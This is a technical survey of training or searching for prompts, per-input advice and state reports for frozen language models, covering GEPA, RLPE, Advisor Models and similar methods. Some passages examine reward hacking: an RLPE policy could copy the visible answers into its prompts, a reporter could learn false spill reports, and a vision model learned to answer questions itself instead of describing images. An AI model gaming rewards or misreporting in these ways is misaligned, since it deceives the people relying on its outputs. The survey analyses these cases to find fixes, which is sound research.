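*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) improves prompts using written comments, called "gradients" by analogy with neural-network training. In each round of its prompt experiments, GPT-3.5 answers three questions and the software grades the answers. GPT-4o then criticizes the answers, explains how the prompt should change, and writes a new prompt. The software keeps the new prompt only if it scores higher on validation. Twelve rounds, using 36 training examples in total, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects and from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics problems.

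This can get stuck, because each round edits the current best prompt. GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keeps a pool of prompts and repeats four steps until it has used up its budget:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the task model with it on a few training questions.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the task model's working, the scores and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message. Ask for a better prompt.
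3. Run the new prompt on the same questions and discard it unless the score improves.
4. If it does improve, test it on a validation set and add it to the pool.

In step 1, GEPA chooses a prompt to edit based on which prompts do best on each validation question. Suppose there are ten questions, and prompt A solves only questions 1 to 8 while prompt B solves only 9 and 10. GEPA keeps B because it may contain an instruction that A lacks, whereas a search that always edits its best prompt would ignore B. GEPA picks each prompt in proportion to the number of questions on which it scores highest, so here it picks A 80% of the time and B 20%. On four tasks with the language model Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the best prompt.

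The resulting prompts can be long and specific. For a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, the starting prompt was only a request for a second query. GEPA's version included examples and an explanation that the second search should look for what the first one missed.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO. GEPA scored higher on five of six tasks and averaged 54.9 against GRPO's 48.9, using between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task while GRPO used 24,000. GRPO scored higher on the sixth, a mathematics competition, by 38% to 32%. However, GRPO trained Qwen3 8B itself, the model doing the task, so the result doesn't show that GEPA beats a trained prompting policy. The GRPO runs were also rather weak. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that need several documents, 24,000 rollouts raised the score by one point, while GEPA raised it by 20. Updating all the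 weights instead of a small add-on gave similar results, so the use of an add-on is unlikely to explain the weak runs.

### Giving the criticism to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning can use written criticism too. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their *experience buffer* stores earlier prompts with their rewards and a critic model's written comments on the failures. At each step, Flash-Lite reads a sample from the buffer and writes several new prompts. Flash attempts the task with them, the critic comments, and GRPO updates Flash-Lite. A new prompt enters the buffer if its reward is close enough to the best in its batch.

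The buffer made training faster but had little effect on the final score. On Dyck Languages, where the task is to find the first mistake in reasoning about nested brackets, training converged after 102 steps with the buffer and 195 without it. Accuracy was 91.3% with the buffer and 88.7% without it. The critic's calls add to the cost of each step, so halving the number of steps does not halve the total cost.

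GEPA reached 79.2% on the same task, well below the trained policy even without the buffer. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, the policy scored 90.1% without a buffer, against 67.5% for GEPA. It also beat GEPA without a buffer on two tool-use tasks, handling shop orders (91.3% against 82.6%) and airline bookings (83.3% against 79.2%). The two puzzle tests had fewer than 50 questions each, but the gaps there are too large to be mostly luck. The airline gap could easily be due to luck. For Dyck Languages, the policy learned to write prompts that instructed the task model not to rely on the reasoning it was given and to track the brackets itself.

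### RLPE: learning to write a prompt from ten attempts

In these experiments, the trained policy is a way of finding one prompt, and a new task means a new training run. A policy that had learned to diagnose a task model's mistakes could in principle write a good prompt for a new task straight away. RLPE, from Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, trains for this. The policy is qwen-3.5-9b, with 9 billion parameters, and the task model is gpt-oss-20b. One rollout goes as follows:

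1. The task model answers ten questions using a baseline prompt, which usually contains little more than the question.
2. The policy reads the ten *traces*. Each one contains a question, the task model's reasoning and answer, a verdict of correct or wrong, and the correct answer.
3. The policy writes a prompt in two parts, a system prompt (general instructions) and a template with a marked place for the question.
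4. If the output has the wrong format, the reward is −0.1 and the task model doesn't run.
5. Otherwise, the task model answers the same ten questions with the new prompt, and the reward is the fraction it gets right.

A GRPO group consists of eight prompts written from the same ten traces. All eight are scored on the same questions, so a hard set of questions doesn't count against any of them. Suppose seven of the prompts score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the eighth gets −0.1 for having the wrong format. The mean is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so the best prompt gets an advantage of +1.27 and the misformatted one gets −2.27. Even this small penalty puts a misformatted prompt below one that gets every question wrong.

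Singhal and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three benchmarks. Each run had 50 steps, with 32 groups per step and 8 rollouts per group, which makes 12,800 prompts. If the task model answers each question once per prompt, it produces up to 128,000 answers per run. A run took 9 to 14 hours on five Nvidia B200 GPUs.

The policy sees the correct answers to the same ten questions that determine its reward, so it could raise the reward by copying those answers into the prompt. Its instructions require a prompt that works for the whole benchmark, but the reward doesn't measure this. The good results on separate test questions suggest that the policies mostly learned something more useful. A developer repeating the method could remove this incentive by scoring each prompt on ten other questions.

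### Removing questions that no prompt affects

If the task model gets a question right with every prompt, or wrong with every prompt, the question adds the same amount to all eight rewards. It can't help GRPO to tell the prompts apart, but the task model still has to answer it. Singhal and colleagues therefore filtered the training questions by *prompt sensitivity*. They collected some prompts that had done well in early experiments and some that had done badly, and ran the questions five or six times with each set. They kept a question only if

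p_high > p_low

where p_high and p_low are the fractions of correct answers with the good and bad prompts. On some benchmarks this removed up to half of the training questions. They left the validation and test questions alone, so the filter doesn't flatter the final scores.

With so few runs, the filter is imprecise. If the task model gets a question right half the time whatever the prompt, then with five runs per set, the good prompts will come out ahead by chance 38% of the time, and the filter will keep the question. The filter also needs good prompts to begin with. If a question is solvable only with an instruction that nobody has tried yet, both fractions are zero and the filter discards it, even though the policy might have learned something new from it.

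### How good the prompts were

Singhal and colleagues tested each policy by giving it ten different sets of ten traces and averaging the test accuracy of the ten prompts it wrote. They gave the same traces and instructions to the untrained policy and to two leading commercial models of mid-2026, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5. GEPA and TextGrad used gpt-5.6-sol as their critic and could also choose their final prompt using hundreds of validation questions.

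| Source of the prompt | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | PlanBench (stacking blocks) | JustLogic (deduction, no RLPE training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 0.348 | 0.153 | 0.052 | 0.484 |
| Untrained policy | 0.403 | 0.197 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| RLPE | 0.516 | 0.275 | 0.466 | 0.530 to 0.544 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.448 | 0.230 | 0.435 | 0.596 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.414 | 0.222 | 0.581 | 0.554 |
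| GEPA | below RLPE | below RLPE | 0.508 | 0.655 |
| TextGrad | below RLPE | below RLPE | 0.515 | 0.584 |

The comparison with the untrained policy is the clearest evidence that training worked, because nothing else differed. On all three training benchmarks, RLPE's gain over the baseline prompt was more than twice the untrained policy's. On Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a 9-billion-parameter policy also wrote better prompts than the much larger commercial models.

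The PlanBench results are less favourable, and the ranking depends partly on the grader. During training, the grader accepted any valid plan. Many of the prompts from the commercial models told the task model to put every block on the table and then rebuild the stacks, which always works but takes many moves. The test in the table accepts only the shortest plans. This stricter rule lowered gpt-5.6-sol's score by 23.0 points and RLPE's by 15.9, so gpt-5.6-sol would lead by about 0.665 to 0.625 under the original rule.

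Some of the gains probably come from making the task model reason for longer. The model ran at its low reasoning setting, and Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which a higher setting raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more. One learned prompt bans phrases such as "I guess" and "probably" and requires the model to write out every step. A developer can also get longer reasoning by raising the setting, so it makes sense to try that before training a policy.

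### Revising prompts

Developers revise prompts more often than they write them from scratch. Singhal and colleagues gave every model the same ten prompts to revise, all written by the untrained policy, along with traces of how those prompts performed. The trained policy's revisions gained 9.6 points on Enigmata, compared with 2.8 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2.0 for claude-opus-5. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, all three gained between 4 and 5 points.

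RLPE never trained on revising prompts, so its 9.6-point improvement shows transfer. But this raised the score only from 0.403 to about 0.50, slightly below the 0.516 that the same policy reached when it wrote prompts from scratch, so starting from the weak prompts gave it no advantage.

When models revised their own prompts, almost all gains were below 3 points. The exception was the untrained policy on PlanBench, which started very low and gained about 9. After one round of writing from ten traces, these models seem to have found most of the problems they can diagnose, so running the policy repeatedly is not a substitute for a search that tests many prompts.

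### Moving to another model or task

The Enigmata policy also wrote prompts for task models that it had not trained with, after reading ten of each new model's own traces at a time:

| Task model | Average change in accuracy (points) | Change with the best of ten prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (used in training) | +16.8 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 | not compared here |
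| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 | +8.5 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 | not compared here |
| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 | not compared here |
| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 | +2.8 |

The gains carried over well to a larger model from the same family, but on average the prompts made three of the four models from other families slightly worse. The best-of-ten figures are also optimistic, because Singhal and colleagues picked the best prompt by its score on the test questions, whereas a developer would need separate validation questions to find it. Prompts found by search can also work on other models. Those GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts it wrote for GPT-4.1 mini directly.

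JustLogic tests transfer to a new task. The three trained policies scored between 0.530 and 0.544, compared with 0.500 for the untrained policy, so they had learned something general about writing prompts. But gpt-5.6-sol, given the same kind of traces, scored 0.596 with no special training. GEPA scored highest, at 0.655, but it had 4,900 questions available for its search and another 490 for choosing the final prompt, while each RLPE prompt was based on ten traces.

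### When search is enough

For a single task, search is usually the better place to start. GEPA's budgets were 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts, each on one question, whereas an RLPE run can need 128,000 answers from the task model. That is roughly 20 to 70 times as many, which matters a lot if the task model is an expensive commercial one. Search also needs no GPUs for training, and it works especially well when the grader can give written feedback on failures.

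Search is limited mainly by the model that writes the revisions. If that model wrongly predicts what will help the task model, it can keep proposing the wrong kind of change. Reinforcement learning can correct such errors because it makes prompts that work more likely, even when no model could explain why they work. This may be why trained policies beat GEPA on Enigmata, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and the Gemini tasks, even though GEPA used gpt-5.6-sol as its critic on the first two.

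Training is therefore most attractive when search has stopped improving, the task model will stay in use for a long time, and a small gain in accuracy is worth a lot. The evidence for training one policy and reusing it on many tasks is weaker, because on JustLogic a developer would have done better by asking gpt-5.6-sol to write the prompt. Training and search both produce a single prompt that is used for every input, whereas Asawa and colleagues' advisor, which they also compared with GEPA, writes new advice for each input.

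## Training a model to advise on each input and at each step

A module that writes new advice for each input could add a reminder about the robot's weak gripper only when the job involves something heavy. But the module has to keep running after training, so the developer has to run two models instead of one.

If the task model answers once, choosing advice is a one-step decision process in which the input is the state, the advice is the action, and the answer determines the reward. If the task model is an agent that acts many times, the module can advise it repeatedly. Early advice then affects which situations the agent encounters later, so choosing advice becomes a sequential decision problem.

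### Keywords for each article

In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to write hints for ChatGPT. In their main experiment, ChatGPT summarised news articles. Its summaries were good but often emphasised different points from the dataset's reference summaries. The small model, a version of T5 with at most 750 million parameters, read each article and listed keywords for the summary to cover.

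In the first stage, T5 learned by imitation. Software extracted keywords from each article and kept those that also appeared in the reference summary, and T5 was trained to predict them from the article alone. These keywords were only a guess at what would help ChatGPT, so a second stage used PPO to reward T5 according to the summaries ChatGPT wrote with its keywords. ChatGPT wrote four summaries for each list of keywords, and the reward was ten times their average ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. A penalty kept T5 close to how it behaved after the first stage. The version of PPO used, NLPO, also limited each choice to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, so T5 didn't have to explore the whole vocabulary.

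The policy also received 1 for each keyword that appeared in the reference summary and −0.2 for each one that didn't. If a keyword has probability q of appearing, its expected reward is

q − 0.2(1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is above 1/6, so this part of the reward favours long lists with many wrong guesses. Only the ROUGE part depends on what ChatGPT does with the hint. Li and colleagues found that the keyword rewards made training faster and more stable, which is a common reason to add a reward that comes before the real one.

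The gains on summaries were small, about one or two points on ROUGE and similar measures after training on 1,000 to 4,000 articles. The method did much better on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which customers book hotels, restaurants and other services. The policy wrote a short code for the next reply, such as "tell the customer which hotels are available and ask which area they prefer", and ChatGPT turned it into a sentence. Training the policy on only 80 conversations raised ChatGPT's overall score from 68.4 to 82.8 after imitation and to 96.7 after reinforcement learning. Eight systems trained on all 8,438 conversations scored between 85.0 and 110.4.

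The reward in this experiment was BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference text. ChatGPT's BLEU score on the test set hardly changed, from 10.5 to 10.2, but the share of conversations in which it answered all the customer's requests rose from 44% to 82%. The hints apparently changed what ChatGPT told the customer without changing its style. The reward worked well, but partly by luck, because it didn't measure whether customers got what they asked for.

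### Reflections after a failed attempt

Retroformer, a method by Yao and colleagues, produces advice after an agent has failed, whereas a keyword list is written before the task model has done anything. A 7-billion-parameter model reads the whole failed attempt and writes a *reflection*, which diagnoses the mistake and proposes a new plan. The software adds the reflection to the frozen agent's prompt for the next attempt. The reflection-writing model's reward is the change in return between the two attempts.

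Training takes place on stored data, in four steps:

1. Run the agent on training tasks. After each failure, sample two reflections, try both, and record which one helped more.
2. Train the reflection model to imitate the reflections that raised the return.
3. Train a separate *reward model* to predict which reflection in a pair did better.
4. Use PPO to train the reflection model to write reflections that the reward model scores highly.

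For HotPotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, this produced 3,383 reflections, of which 1,084 helped. The other two environments supplied only 523 and 267. PPO needs no new agent runs in step 4, which saves compute, but it optimises the reward model's predictions, which can be wrong. The finished system also uses the reward model at test time, sampling several reflections and keeping the one with the highest score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting better reflections rather than writing better ones.

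The fairest comparison is with Reflexion, an earlier method in which an untrained model writes the reflections, because both methods give the agent extra attempts. These are the success rates with GPT-3 as the agent:

| | HotPotQA (questions) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 34% | 63% | 33% |
| One retry, Reflexion | 42% | 77% | 35% |
| One retry, Retroformer | 48% | 98% | 34% |
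| Four retries, Reflexion | 50% | 84% | 35% |
| Four retries, Retroformer | 54% | 100% | 36% |

Retroformer's gain over Reflexion is convincing only on ALFWorld. After four retries, Retroformer had solved all 134 tasks there, and Reflexion had solved 113. On HotPotQA and WebShop, which had 100 test tasks each, Retroformer finished ahead by four tasks and one task, respectively.

The kinds of failure probably explain much of this. In one ALFWorld attempt, the agent was supposed to heat a mug but kept examining the same stove burner. A reflection that names the missing action can break such a loop. Fixing shopping failures more often requires better search queries and more exploration, and Yao and colleagues conclude that written feedback may not be the best approach there.

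They also used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the 7-billion-parameter model to act by itself. It succeeded on 27% of HotPotQA questions, 60% of ALFWorld tasks and 30% of WebShop tasks, slightly worse than GPT-3 with no retries. This is only weak evidence against direct training because the algorithm represented each written action as an average of word vectors, which suits text commands poorly.

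Reflections also work only if the environment reports the failure and allows a fresh start. A text game can be reset, but a robot that has knocked a jug off the table can't try the same task again.

### Dividing a task into steps

*Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small *controller* with 8 billion parameters to plan during the first attempt, guiding a larger model that is available only through an API. For a mathematics problem, the guidance is a list of simpler questions; for a household task, a series of subgoals; and for a personalised reply, a summary of the user's history. The controller receives its earlier guidance and the larger model's replies when it writes the next piece of guidance. The reward depends on whether the final result is correct.

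The controller first learns to imitate guidance written by GPT-3.5. It then trains by *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which learns from pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The software runs the system several times on the same input and pairs a successful run with a failed one. If g⁺ is the guidance from the success and g⁻ the guidance from the failure, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log p_new(g⁺)/p_old(g⁺) − log p_new(g⁻)/p_old(g⁻) ] )

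Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly the controller may depart from its previous version, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities the controller gives the guidance before and after the update. The loss falls when successful guidance becomes more likely relative to failed guidance. The larger model's probabilities would appear in both the numerator and denominator of each fraction, so they cancel and training does not require them.

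The updated controller then produces the runs for the next round. DPO needs no critic or reward model, but it can learn only from inputs that produced both a success and a failure.

In the first version of the paper, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested the controller in ALFWorld with GPT-3.5 carrying out the plans. The success rate was 81.3% with an untrained controller and 95.5% with a trained one. AdaPlanner, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, reached 88.1%. Much of the system's ability came from having a second model plan at all, and training added about 14 percentage points. The trained controller also worked with other language models without further training.

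### Three forms of Advisor Models

Hint keywords and Matryoshka Pilot both start with imitation, so they need examples of good guidance, and their guidance follows a fixed format for each task. Advisor Models, by Asawa and colleagues, removes both requirements. Its advisor is an ordinary instruction-following model, usually with about 7 billion parameters, that writes free-form advice and is trained with GRPO from the start.

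There are three forms:

- **Two steps.** The advisor reads the input and writes advice. The task model reads both and answers.
- **Three steps.** The task model first answers alone. The advisor reads that attempt and comments on it, and the task model writes a revised answer.
- **Multi-turn.** The advisor writes advice at the start of a long task. After every five actions by the agent, it reads those actions and their results and writes more.

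The three-step form makes the advisor's job easier, because finding an error in an answer usually takes less skill than anticipating it. On the tax problems described below, the advisor trained better with this form than with the two-step form. The three-step form doubles the number of calls to the task model only after training, because during training the developer can generate the first attempts once and reuse them.

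In the multi-turn form, the interval between pieces of advice is a compromise, because advice after every action would give the advisor more influence but require more calls. Asawa and colleagues also let the agent decide when to ask for advice, but the agents hardly ever asked, and training could not teach them to because their weights were frozen. Advice on request ought to be the most efficient arrangement if agents did ask, since an agent needs help mainly when it is stuck.

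The trainer scores each piece of advice on a single answer, so the reward is noisy. Averaging the reward over several answers to the same advice would reduce the noise, as in the ChatGPT experiments, where ChatGPT wrote four summaries for each list of keywords. Asawa and colleagues considered this but found the extra calls too expensive.

### Tax returns

In RuleArena Taxes, a model receives a person's financial details and the full filing instructions, then calculates the tax the person owes or the refund due. The reward is 1 for the correct amount and 0 otherwise. Asawa and colleagues used the easiest level and the three-step form. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right by itself, 52.0% with an untrained advisor, and 76.8% with a trained one.

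Adding an untrained advisor made the system worse, and about half of the gain from training came from undoing that damage. An untrained advisor can object to a correct answer, and the task model may then change it. The task model alone is therefore the right baseline. With the trained advisor, the system scores 24.8 points higher than the untrained pipeline, but only 12 points higher than the task model, GPT-4.1 mini, on its own.

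The trained advisor also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a stronger model that was not used in the training, from 67.2% to 85.6%, a relative improvement of 27.4%. In an older abstract on the website of ICML, the conference that published the paper, Asawa and colleagues report a 71% improvement for GPT-5, but the revised paper replaces this with the GPT-5.2 result.

The test set had only 25 tax returns. All of these scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which fits five runs on each return. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the models' answers, but a different 25 returns could easily shift any one of these scores by 10 points. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable than the scores themselves, because every system was tested on the same returns. It is reasonable to believe that the advisor helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

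### Translation from Kalamang

The task model received each Kalamang sentence along with translations of similar phrases. The reward was chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the characters in a translation match those in a reference translation. Asawa and colleagues used the two-step form to train on 200 sentences and tested on 50.

With a trained advisor, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 33.1 to 45.8. An untrained advisor left it at 33.2, so the gain came from the training. A human expert scored 51.6. GEPA, which uses written criticism to search for better prompts, scored 33.0 when given the same number of reward evaluations. A static prompt would have to contain vocabulary and grammar for every sentence that might come up, whereas the advisor can store what it learns in its weights and give only the advice the current sentence needs.

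Asawa and colleagues used the same task to compare advice with direct reinforcement learning. The task model was Qwen2.5 7B, an open model. They trained either its weights or a 3-billion-parameter advisor for it, each for 20 passes through the data. The baseline score was 31.17. Direct training raised it to 42.38, and the advisor raised it to 38.98, about 70% of the gain from direct training.

Both scores were still rising when training stopped, so longer training could widen or narrow the gap. Direct training also has the advantage that the system still needs only one model afterward. On this evidence, direct training is the better choice if the weights are available and the developer doesn't mind changing them.

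### Fewer steps for a coding agent

The multi-turn experiment tried to make a coding agent faster without making it less reliable. The agent had to fix problems in Tenacity, a Python library. Asawa and colleagues removed training problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in all of five attempts, leaving 56, and tested on 49 others. The reward was 0 for a failure, and for a success it was

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

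A fix in 20 steps therefore earned a reward of 0.75, and a fix in 10 earned 0.875. Halving the steps raised the reward much less than a failure lowered it, so the advisor had little incentive to rush the agent into mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fixed 61.2% of the problems in an average of 19.1 steps. Telling it in the prompt to be efficient made no clear difference. With an untrained advisor, it averaged 13.7 steps but fixed only 52.6%. The trained advisor brought the success rate back to 61.2% and raised the average only slightly, to 14.4 steps. If every run took the average number of steps, the expected rewards would be about 0.47 for the agent alone, 0.44 with the untrained advisor and 0.50 with the trained one, so the reward correctly ranks the system with the untrained advisor last, despite its speed.

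The advice became shorter after training. For one problem about a property called `statistics`, the untrained advisor wrote a multi-part plan with sample code for a fix it couldn't check. The trained advisor told the agent to search the code for "statistics", which was sensible before anyone had looked at the files. The advisor would give more advice after five actions, so it didn't need to plan further ahead.

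Advisor Models cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's steps from 19.1 to 14.4 (24.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro's from 31.7 to 26.3 (about 17%), while both models maintained their success rates. The abstract mistakenly gives the 24.6% figure for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Preferences that nobody states

In the personalisation experiments, the system wrote reviews for five named users, each with a preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words. The prompt contained the user's name but not the preference, and the only feedback was a number:

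reward = 1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

One user, Matei, wanted reviews of 10 words. Before training, the advisor invented a preference and recommended 500 to 600 words, which would earn a reward of about 0.02. After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words. The average reward reached 0.94 out of 1. The trained advisor scored 99.6% in a similar experiment on reading level and 0.948 in another on the style of worked mathematics solutions. In both, GEPA and a method that writes a profile of each user barely improved on the untrained system.

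The advisor also beat a prompt that listed every user's true preference. With 100 users, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 without help, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with the advisor. The list is a weak baseline, however, because GPT-4o mini had to find the right user among 100 and then meet the target length. Ordinary software could avoid that search by looking up the user and inserting one line, such as "Write 10 words". The experiments do show that an advisor can discover preferences from scores alone, but a developer might then do just as well to store them in a table.

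To discover a user's preference, the advisor has to try the right kind of advice. In the main experiment, its instructions included a hint to think about length, and the reward reached 0.941 after five passes through the training data. Without that hint, the reward was 0.749 after five passes and took 20 to reach 0.941. The advisor also can't know the preference behind an unfamiliar name until it has trained on that user's scores.

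### Moving an advisor to another task model

Since advice is ordinary text, any language model can read it. Asawa and colleagues tested their trained advisors with several other task models:

| Task | Task model | Alone | With the trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (accuracy) | GPT-4.1 mini (used in training) | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang (chrF) | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
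| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Coding (steps, fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (used in training) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length (reward) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.836 |

In the Kalamang results, the three models start 13 points apart but finish within 3 points of each other, so the advisor seems to supply much the same knowledge to each. A developer could check this by scoring the advisor's own translations. If they also scored around 45, the task model would be adding little.

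On taxes, the stronger model gained more than the one used in training. One plausible reason is that comments on a calculation help only a model that can carry out the correction, though with 25 test examples the difference could also be luck. Review length transfers well because nearly any model can follow an instruction to write ten words.

These transfer results are more encouraging than those for RLPE's static prompts, which slightly hurt three of four models from other families. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. But a prompt that corrects one model's reasoning habits is naturally more specific to that model than a fact about a user or a language.

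### When advice can't help

An advisor needs information that the task model doesn't have. Asawa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter advisor for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found no significant improvement after 20 passes through the data. They conclude that the advisor could learn nothing about these problems that GPT-4o mini didn't already know. The successful experiments all gave the advisor access to something the task model lacked, such as a user's preferences or the vocabulary of a rare language.

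Good advice can also fail because the task model doesn't follow it. *PilotRL* (2025) addresses this by first training the acting model to follow a plan, then improving the plans, and finally training both abilities together. With a frozen task model, only the middle stage is possible, so the advisor has to learn which kinds of advice the model already follows. This limitation may account for part of the gap between advice and direct training on Kalamang.

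### Choosing between advice and a static prompt

A static prompt adds only its own length to each input. Two-step advice adds one call to a small model, which must finish before the task model can start, so the user waits longer. Three-step advice adds that call and a second call to the task model, so it roughly doubles the cost if the task model accounts for most of it.

On long agent tasks, an advisor can pay for itself by reducing the number of steps the agent takes. With advice at the start and after every five actions, a typical 14-step run by Gemini 2.5 Flash needs three advisor calls and saves almost five agent calls. Gemini 3 Pro needs about six advisor calls to save a little over five steps, and GPT-5 needs two to save one. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the advisor is worthwhile only if a call to it costs less than an agent step. That is likely if the advisor is a small model, but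 not certain once the developer includes the cost of keeping a GPU available.

Li and colleagues tested fairly directly whether adapting to each input helps. Their policy wrote a different opening phrase for each mathematics question, in the style of "Let's think step by step", and they compared it with 15 fixed phrases. On 250 arithmetic questions, InstructGPT's accuracy with the fixed phrases ranged from 42.8% to 81.6%. With the trained policy it reached 84.0%, six more correct answers than with the best fixed phrase. On a harder test of 254 questions, the policy was ahead by one. The comparison slightly favors the fixed phrases, because the best of the 15 was picked by its score on the test questions themselves. Even so, choosing a good fixed phrase improved accuracy far more than varying the phrase for each question.

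Advice per input is much easier to justify when the useful information differs between inputs and won't all fit in one prompt, as with Kalamang. If there is little information and it is already known, a lookup is simpler. If the task model mainly needs better general habits, a static prompt can describe them once.

A static prompt is also easier to check, because a developer can read it before releasing the system. An advisor generates new advice for each input, so nobody can read it in advance, and an unusual input may produce bad advice that the task model then follows. The three-step form offers some protection because it produces an answer both before and after the advice. The software can record every case where the advice changed the answer and send it to a person for review.

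## Translating the environment's state for the model or for the policy

An advisor adds suggestions to information that the task model can usually read already, whereas a state translator supplies the information itself. The translator can be a trainable module that describes the environment's state to a frozen language model, or it can be the frozen language model, whose output a trainable policy then uses.

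The reward trains the translator when the translation goes to the language model. When the translation goes to the policy, the reward usually trains the policy instead, and the translator changes only if someone rewrites its prompt or code.

### A reporter trained on the final reward

*Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-part system that works in a small grid world containing four objects. The planner is a frozen Chinchilla language model that takes the task as text and generates instructions. The actor is a small network that takes the grid as pixels and had already learned, by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions to pick up or examine a named object. The reporter describes in text what happened. The software adds every instruction and report to the planner's prompt, which begins with five solved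 examples. The planner then generates its next instruction.

The first experiments used a hand-coded reporter that was always accurate. In the conditional task, the planner reads that if one object is "good", the actor should pick up a second object, and otherwise a third. The actor can find out whether the first object is good only by examining it. A planner with 7 billion parameters chose the right object 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two. A planner with 70 billion parameters chose correctly 96% of the time. A better reporter could not have helped the smaller planner much, because that planner already had all the information it needed.

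For comparison, Dasgupta and colleagues trained the actor directly on the whole task, with the reports as an extra input. After 140 million frames of experience, it succeeded about 33% of the time, no better than picking at random among the three objects named in the task. On a second task, finding the one good object among four, it reached about 25%, which is also chance. It had not learned to examine anything first, probably because examining an object earns no reward by itself. This doesn't show that a direct policy can't learn the task. Dasgupta and colleagues expect better architectures and exploration methods to help a lot, and the planner had five examples of the right strategy in its prompt while the actor had none.

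They then had the reporter describe irrelevant events, such as "I have moved left", 20% of the time on the search task. Success fell, though not dramatically, and it fell more with the smaller planner. The larger planner often repeated its instruction until it got a useful report, or went through the objects again. Adding examples of this repetition to the prompt restored the larger planner's original performance, but only part of the smaller one's. A large planner can therefore tolerate some useless reports, but each one requires another call to a large model. The experiment didn't include false reports, which are more dangerous because repeating the instruction doesn't expose them.

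In the last experiment, the right choice depended on whether an object was close to the wall, which only the pixels showed. The reporter was now a trainable network that saw the same pixels as the actor and reported either that the object was close to the wall or that it was far from it. Its only feedback was the reward at the end of the episode for picking up the right object. Its training converged after 500 frames, compared with about 100,000 for the actor, but the 500 frames took a long time to collect because each episode can call the planner several times.

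### Why the reporter learned to tell the truth

This experiment rewards picking up the right object and has no separate reward for true reports. The reporter learned to tell the truth because the planner already interpreted both statements correctly and its weights could not change. Suppose a planner acts correctly on a report 96% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. A true report then earns 0.96 on average and a false one earns 0.04, so training quickly favours the true one. If the planner acts correctly only 58% of the time, true reports still earn more, at 0.58 versus 0.42, but it takes about 76 episodes with each kind of report to separate the averages by two standard errors.

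When the planner is frozen, the reporter has to use words the way the planner already interprets them. If training changed both modules, they could come to use "close" to mean far and still earn the full reward.

By the same reasoning, a reporter would learn to give false reports if they raised the reward. Suppose the household robot's planner cleans up 95% of the spills reported as large but only 60% of those reported as small, because it often postpones the small ones. The reward is 1 for a dry table. Reporting every spill as large would raise the success rate on small spills from 60% to 95%, and the reward doesn't penalize false reports. These reports correct for a fault in the planner, but they would become harmful if the developer later installed a planner that called the owner about every spill reported as large.

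Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) encountered a related problem in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, where they trained a vision model to describe images for a frozen, text-only reasoning model. The images came with mathematics and science questions, and the vision model earned a reward if the reasoning model then answered correctly. During training, the vision model increasingly answered the questions itself instead of describing the images, which earned the reward without improving its descriptions. Gou and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.1 from the reward for a correct answer that came without a description. With this penalty, more than 95% of outputs contained a description throughout the first 150 steps. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 50.5% before this stage of training, 52.2% after training without the penalty and 53.2% after training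 with it.

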